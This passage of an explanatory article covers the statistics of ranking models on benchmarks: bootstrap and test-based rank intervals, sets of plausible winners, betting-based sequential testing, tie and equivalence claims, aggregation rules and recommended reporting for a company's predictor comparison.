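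### Why the plain bootstrap misses ties

A common shortcut is to resample the items many times, rank the models each time and take the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Philippov and colleagues report such ranges beside each model's accuracy.

Neuhof and Benjamini simulated many benchmarks to compare bootstrap intervals for ranks with intervals built from tests. The bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models had equal true scores, but only 66% of the time when some were tied. With ties, the intervals built from tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time. In one setting with ties, which had 30 models and 200 items, the bootstrap intervals were narrower, spanning 25% of the possible ranks on average compared with 33% for the intervals built from tests, but they contained the true ranks only 57% of the time.

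The bootstrap fails on ties because a lucky lead carries over into the redraws, so the lucky model's interval leaves out the lower positions. The bootstrap underestimates the winner's excess for the same reason. Neuhof and Benjamini require the interval to contain every position that a tied model could occupy, so if five models tie for first, each interval must cover 1 to 5. The bootstrap would probably miss less often under a definition that counted all tied models as first.

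### Ranks on a new dataset

The same framework also handles several tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to TabArena, a benchmark for predicting outcomes from tables, with 44 models and 51 datasets. They built a marginal rank interval for each model on each dataset. For each model, they then took the 13th smallest of the 51 lower ends and the 39th smallest of the 51 upper ends.

The result is a prediction interval for the model's rank on a new dataset. If the new dataset comes from the same population as the other 51, the lower end of its own rank interval is equally likely to fall in any of the 52 places among theirs. The chance that it falls below the 13th is at most 13/52, or 25%. The upper end adds up to another 25% to the chance of error, and errors within a dataset add up to 5%, so the guaranteed coverage is only 45%. Guaranteeing 90% would require using the smallest lower end and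 the largest upper end across all 51 datasets, which would make many intervals too wide to be useful.

More datasets do not necessarily narrow a prediction interval, because its width also depends on how much a model's rank varies between datasets. CatBoost, which builds decision trees, and RealMLP, a neural network, had identical prediction intervals, but CatBoost's intervals were wide on most individual datasets, while RealMLP's were narrow on some and wide on others. RealMLP's rank was more precise on regression tasks, so a user with a regression problem would learn more from the results on individual datasets than from the prediction interval.

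The dataset-level intervals are probably too narrow because Neuhof and Benjamini ran ordinary paired t-tests on scores from repeated three-fold cross-validation, where the training sets overlap. With 30 folds, the corrected resampled t-test would multiply the standard error by √((1/30 + 1/2)/(1/30)) = 4.

### Which predictors could be the best

A company that only needs to know which predictors could truly be first can use a method called multiple comparisons with the best. This narrower question allows a more precise answer. The analyst drops any candidate that trails at least one rival by more than a critical value. The remaining candidates are the plausible winners.

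With three comparisons against A, the one-sided version of Dunnett's test gives a critical value of 2.06 standard errors. A leads B by 2.33 standard errors, so B drops out, as F does easily. A leads D by only 1.87, so D stays in the set with A.

This method excludes B even though B's simultaneous rank interval includes first place. The rank intervals must correct for 12 tests, while this method corrects for only three per candidate. It needs no correction across candidates, because the set is wrong only if it omits the true best predictor, and only that predictor's three tests can cause the omission.

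*The Leaderboard Lottery* (ICML 2026) used a paired bootstrap to apply this method to data modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across resamples of the prompts, the displayed winner was truly the best model 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets of plausible winners contained 8 to 35 models.

The name in first place is therefore often arbitrary, although choosing the wrong one of 35 nearly equal models costs a user little.

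### Looking at the results as they arrive

The company pays for every labelled prompt, so it might check the ranking after every 100 prompts and stop when A looks clearly ahead. Ordinary rank intervals are valid only if the analyst fixes the number of prompts in advance and computes the intervals once. Each extra check is another chance for a false difference to appear, and the company is more likely to stop at a check where one has appeared.

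In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six models on 2,000 items and inspected the results 200 times. The table gives the share of runs with at least one false statement, which was meant to be at most 5%.

| True accuracies | McNemar's exact test with Holm | Paired z-test with Holm | Betting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six equal | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Ties at ranks 1 and 3 only | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
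| No ties, gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

With one planned look and six equal models, the two ordinary tests had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the excess errors.

Their own method measures the evidence that A is better than B by how much money an imaginary gambler makes betting on A. The gambler starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on A at every prompt. If that fraction is 25%, the money grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the results.

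The best stake depends on the size of the true gap, which is unknown, so the method averages the final amounts of five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. For A against B, the split is 70 to 45, so the gambler who stakes 25% ends with 1.25^70 × 0.75^45, or 14.5 units, while the one who stakes 50% loses almost everything. The average is 5.8 units, far short of 20.

At the same rate, the average would reach 20 after about 1,500 prompts. A single one-sided test at a planned sample size would reach the 5% level after about 500. The first method needs more prompts because it lets the company check the results whenever it likes.

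To get ranks, the method lists every possible ordering of the models, including those with ties. For each ordering, it averages the winnings of all the gamblers who should not profit if that ordering is true, and permanently rejects the ordering once the average reaches 20. It then reports only the statements that hold in all the remaining orderings. The true ordering has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, so with at least 95% probability, every statement at every look is correct. The number of orderings grows from 75 for four models to 545,835 for eight, and Khosravi and Huo give faster versions of the method for larger sets.

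They also applied the method to 395 models from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. It can stop evaluating a model once it has determined, for example, whether that model belongs in the top three. Identifying the top three among all 395 models took 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation. Doing the same for only the 20 best models took 31% of their full evaluation, because their scores are so close.

At a planned look halfway through the evaluation, the method found at least as many differences as the strongest ordinary procedure on five of six benchmarks, but it finds fewer at an early planned look. These comparisons favour the method in one respect, because they concern each model's score on the full fixed benchmark, and uncertainty about that score shrinks to zero as the evaluation nears its end. Claims about new questions would need more data. The set of models must also be fixed in advance, so the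 method does not cover a public leaderboard that keeps adding models.

### Why an unresolved difference is not a tie

Among the four predictors, A does not differ significantly from D (two-sided p = 0.06), nor does D from B (p = 0.64), but A does differ significantly from B before correction (p = 0.02). Putting neighbouring predictors in the same tier whenever their difference is not significant would therefore group A with B, despite the evidence that they differ.

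Joining runs of non-significant neighbours into tied tiers can tie systems that differ significantly. Hyeon and colleagues chose not to do this for their 32 systems, where only eight of the 31 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Joining the other neighbours would have produced nine tiers. Any division of 32 systems into nine tiers puts at least 42 pairs in the same tier. Only 34 of all 496 pairs did not differ significantly, so at least eight pairs that did would have been called tied.

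Other ways of forming tiers avoid the chain but don't show that models in the same tier are equal. Xu and colleagues describe their tiers, such as the 13 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, as groups whose order is unresolved. In Khosravi and Huo's tiers, at least two models have been shown to be better than any model in tier 3, so a tier 3 model's true rank is 3 or worse. Tier 1 contains every model that no other model has been shown to beat, including any with too little data to settle even one comparison.

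The company can claim a tie only if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within its margin. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which compares methods for recognising emotions in text, applies this test first, with a margin of 0.02. If a pair fails, the study labels it different when the corrected p-value is below 0.05 and inconclusive otherwise. The study also reports the smallest margin at which each pair would count as equivalent, so readers can apply their own margin.

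The 90% interval for the difference between D and B runs from −1.3 to 2.3 points. With an equivalence margin of one point, the result is inconclusive. The smallest margin at which they would count as equivalent is 2.3 points.

### Rankings that depend on the averaging rule

The intervals so far are for a score that has already been chosen. When a benchmark has several columns, the ranking also depends on how researchers combine them. Suppose A's recipe beats D's by two points on M1 and loses by half a point on each of M2, M3 and M4. A has the higher average accuracy, by about 0.1 points, but D wins on three of the four language models and has the better average rank.

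Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, tested how much this matters on the multilingual version of MTEB. They combined five ranking methods with three ways of weighting datasets to get 15 rules. They also changed the mix of datasets by putting two datasets in the same group if the models' scores on them had a correlation above 0.9, then drawing one dataset at random from each group.

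Five of the nine English clustering datasets fell into one group, and four of those five were made from scientific preprints. A plain average can therefore favour one kind of text, because it gives that group five-ninths of the weight.

For clustering French text, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-8B stayed at the top with little variation when the ranking rule or the datasets changed, while several mid-ranked models moved much more. At matching sentences with their translations, bge-m3 was stable in all five main languages. Only a few models were consistently strong across different kinds of task.

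Gjorgjevikj and colleagues drew only three alternative mixes of datasets for each case and did not resample the items within a dataset. Their measure shows whether a ranking depends on the rule. Every rule uses the same scores, so a model can rank first under all 15 by luck with the items.

When two rules do disagree on the order, the difference may be noise. *Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of scoring systems that detect what people are doing with objects in images, counts a reversal only when the evidence supports opposite winners under the two scoring methods. A significant change in the size of the gap is not enough, since the same system may lead both times. In the company's example, A's average lead of 0.1 points is far too small to qualify.

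### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Papers often describe the top average score as "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take this phrase to mean more than a higher average, and applies three further tests to pairs of models:

- whether the average gap is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across datasets
- whether the leader wins on more than 60% of datasets
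- whether reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the datasets

Oh compared up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one test. On MMLU, failures were most common among the ten best models, where most claims of superiority are made. The failure rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

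Leading models are close together, so many failures are expected, and Oh did not check what papers had claimed about these pairs. The thresholds also work differently on small benchmarks. A's lead over D across the four language models fails the first two tests but passes the third, because removing even one of four datasets removes 25% of them. Still, Oh usefully recommends matching the wording to what the analysis showed, which takes no extra work.

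### A results table for the company

Suppose the accuracies of all 25 predictors for M1 range from 72.0% down to 63.0%, and any two predictors disagree on about 115 prompts, as A and B do. The table shows six of the 25 predictors.

| Observed rank | Predictor | Accuracy (95% interval) | Lead over B (Dunnett interval) | Plausible winner | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: E4 with C2 | 72.0% (69.2 to 74.8) | 2.5 (−0.7 to 5.7) | Yes | 1 to 13 |
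| 2 | E4 with C5 | 71.0% (68.2 to 73.8) | 1.5 (−1.7 to 4.7) | Yes | 1 to 16 |
| 4 | D: E2 with C3 | 70.0% (67.2 to 72.8) | 0.5 (−2.7 to 3.7) | Yes | 1 to 19 |
| 7 | B: E1 with C1, in use | 69.5% (66.6 to 72.4) | Baseline | Yes | 1 to 20 |
| 21 | F: E5 with C4 | 65.0% (62.0 to 68.0) | −4.5 (−7.6 to −1.4) | No | 9 to 25 |
| 25 | E3 with C1 | 63.0% (60.0 to 66.0) | −6.5 (−9.6 to −3.4) | No | 17 to 25 |

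The rank intervals have simultaneous coverage over 600 ordered pairs, so it takes a lead of about four points to separate two predictors, which makes A's interval very wide. The interval is also cautious, since it is very unlikely that 12 predictors are truly better than A. A lead of only about 2.9 points is enough to exclude a predictor from the set of plausible winners, which contains eight of the 25.

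The company could fairly write, "A had the highest accuracy of 25 predictors on 1,000 prompts. Eight of them, including the one in use, could be the best." It should add that A's accuracy on new prompts is probably between 70.2% and 72.0%, because its 72.0% was the highest of 25 scores. The results don't show that A is the best predictor, or that A and B are equally good.

It should also release:

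- **The mark of every predictor on every prompt**, with an identifier for the prompt and for its template. The 25,000 marks for M1 take up about three kilobytes in compact form. With them, a reader can run any test, change the baseline, resample templates or add a new predictor.
- The log of the search, including the configurations left out of the table.
- The family of comparisons, the correction and the margin for a difference that matters, with the date on which the company fixed them.
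- The difference, interval and uncorrected p-value for every pair.
- The kind of coverage behind the rank intervals, marginal or simultaneous.
- The number of times anyone looked at the results before the evaluation ended, and the rule for stopping.
- For any average over several language models, the weights and the ranking under at least one other rule.
- The code and random seeds.
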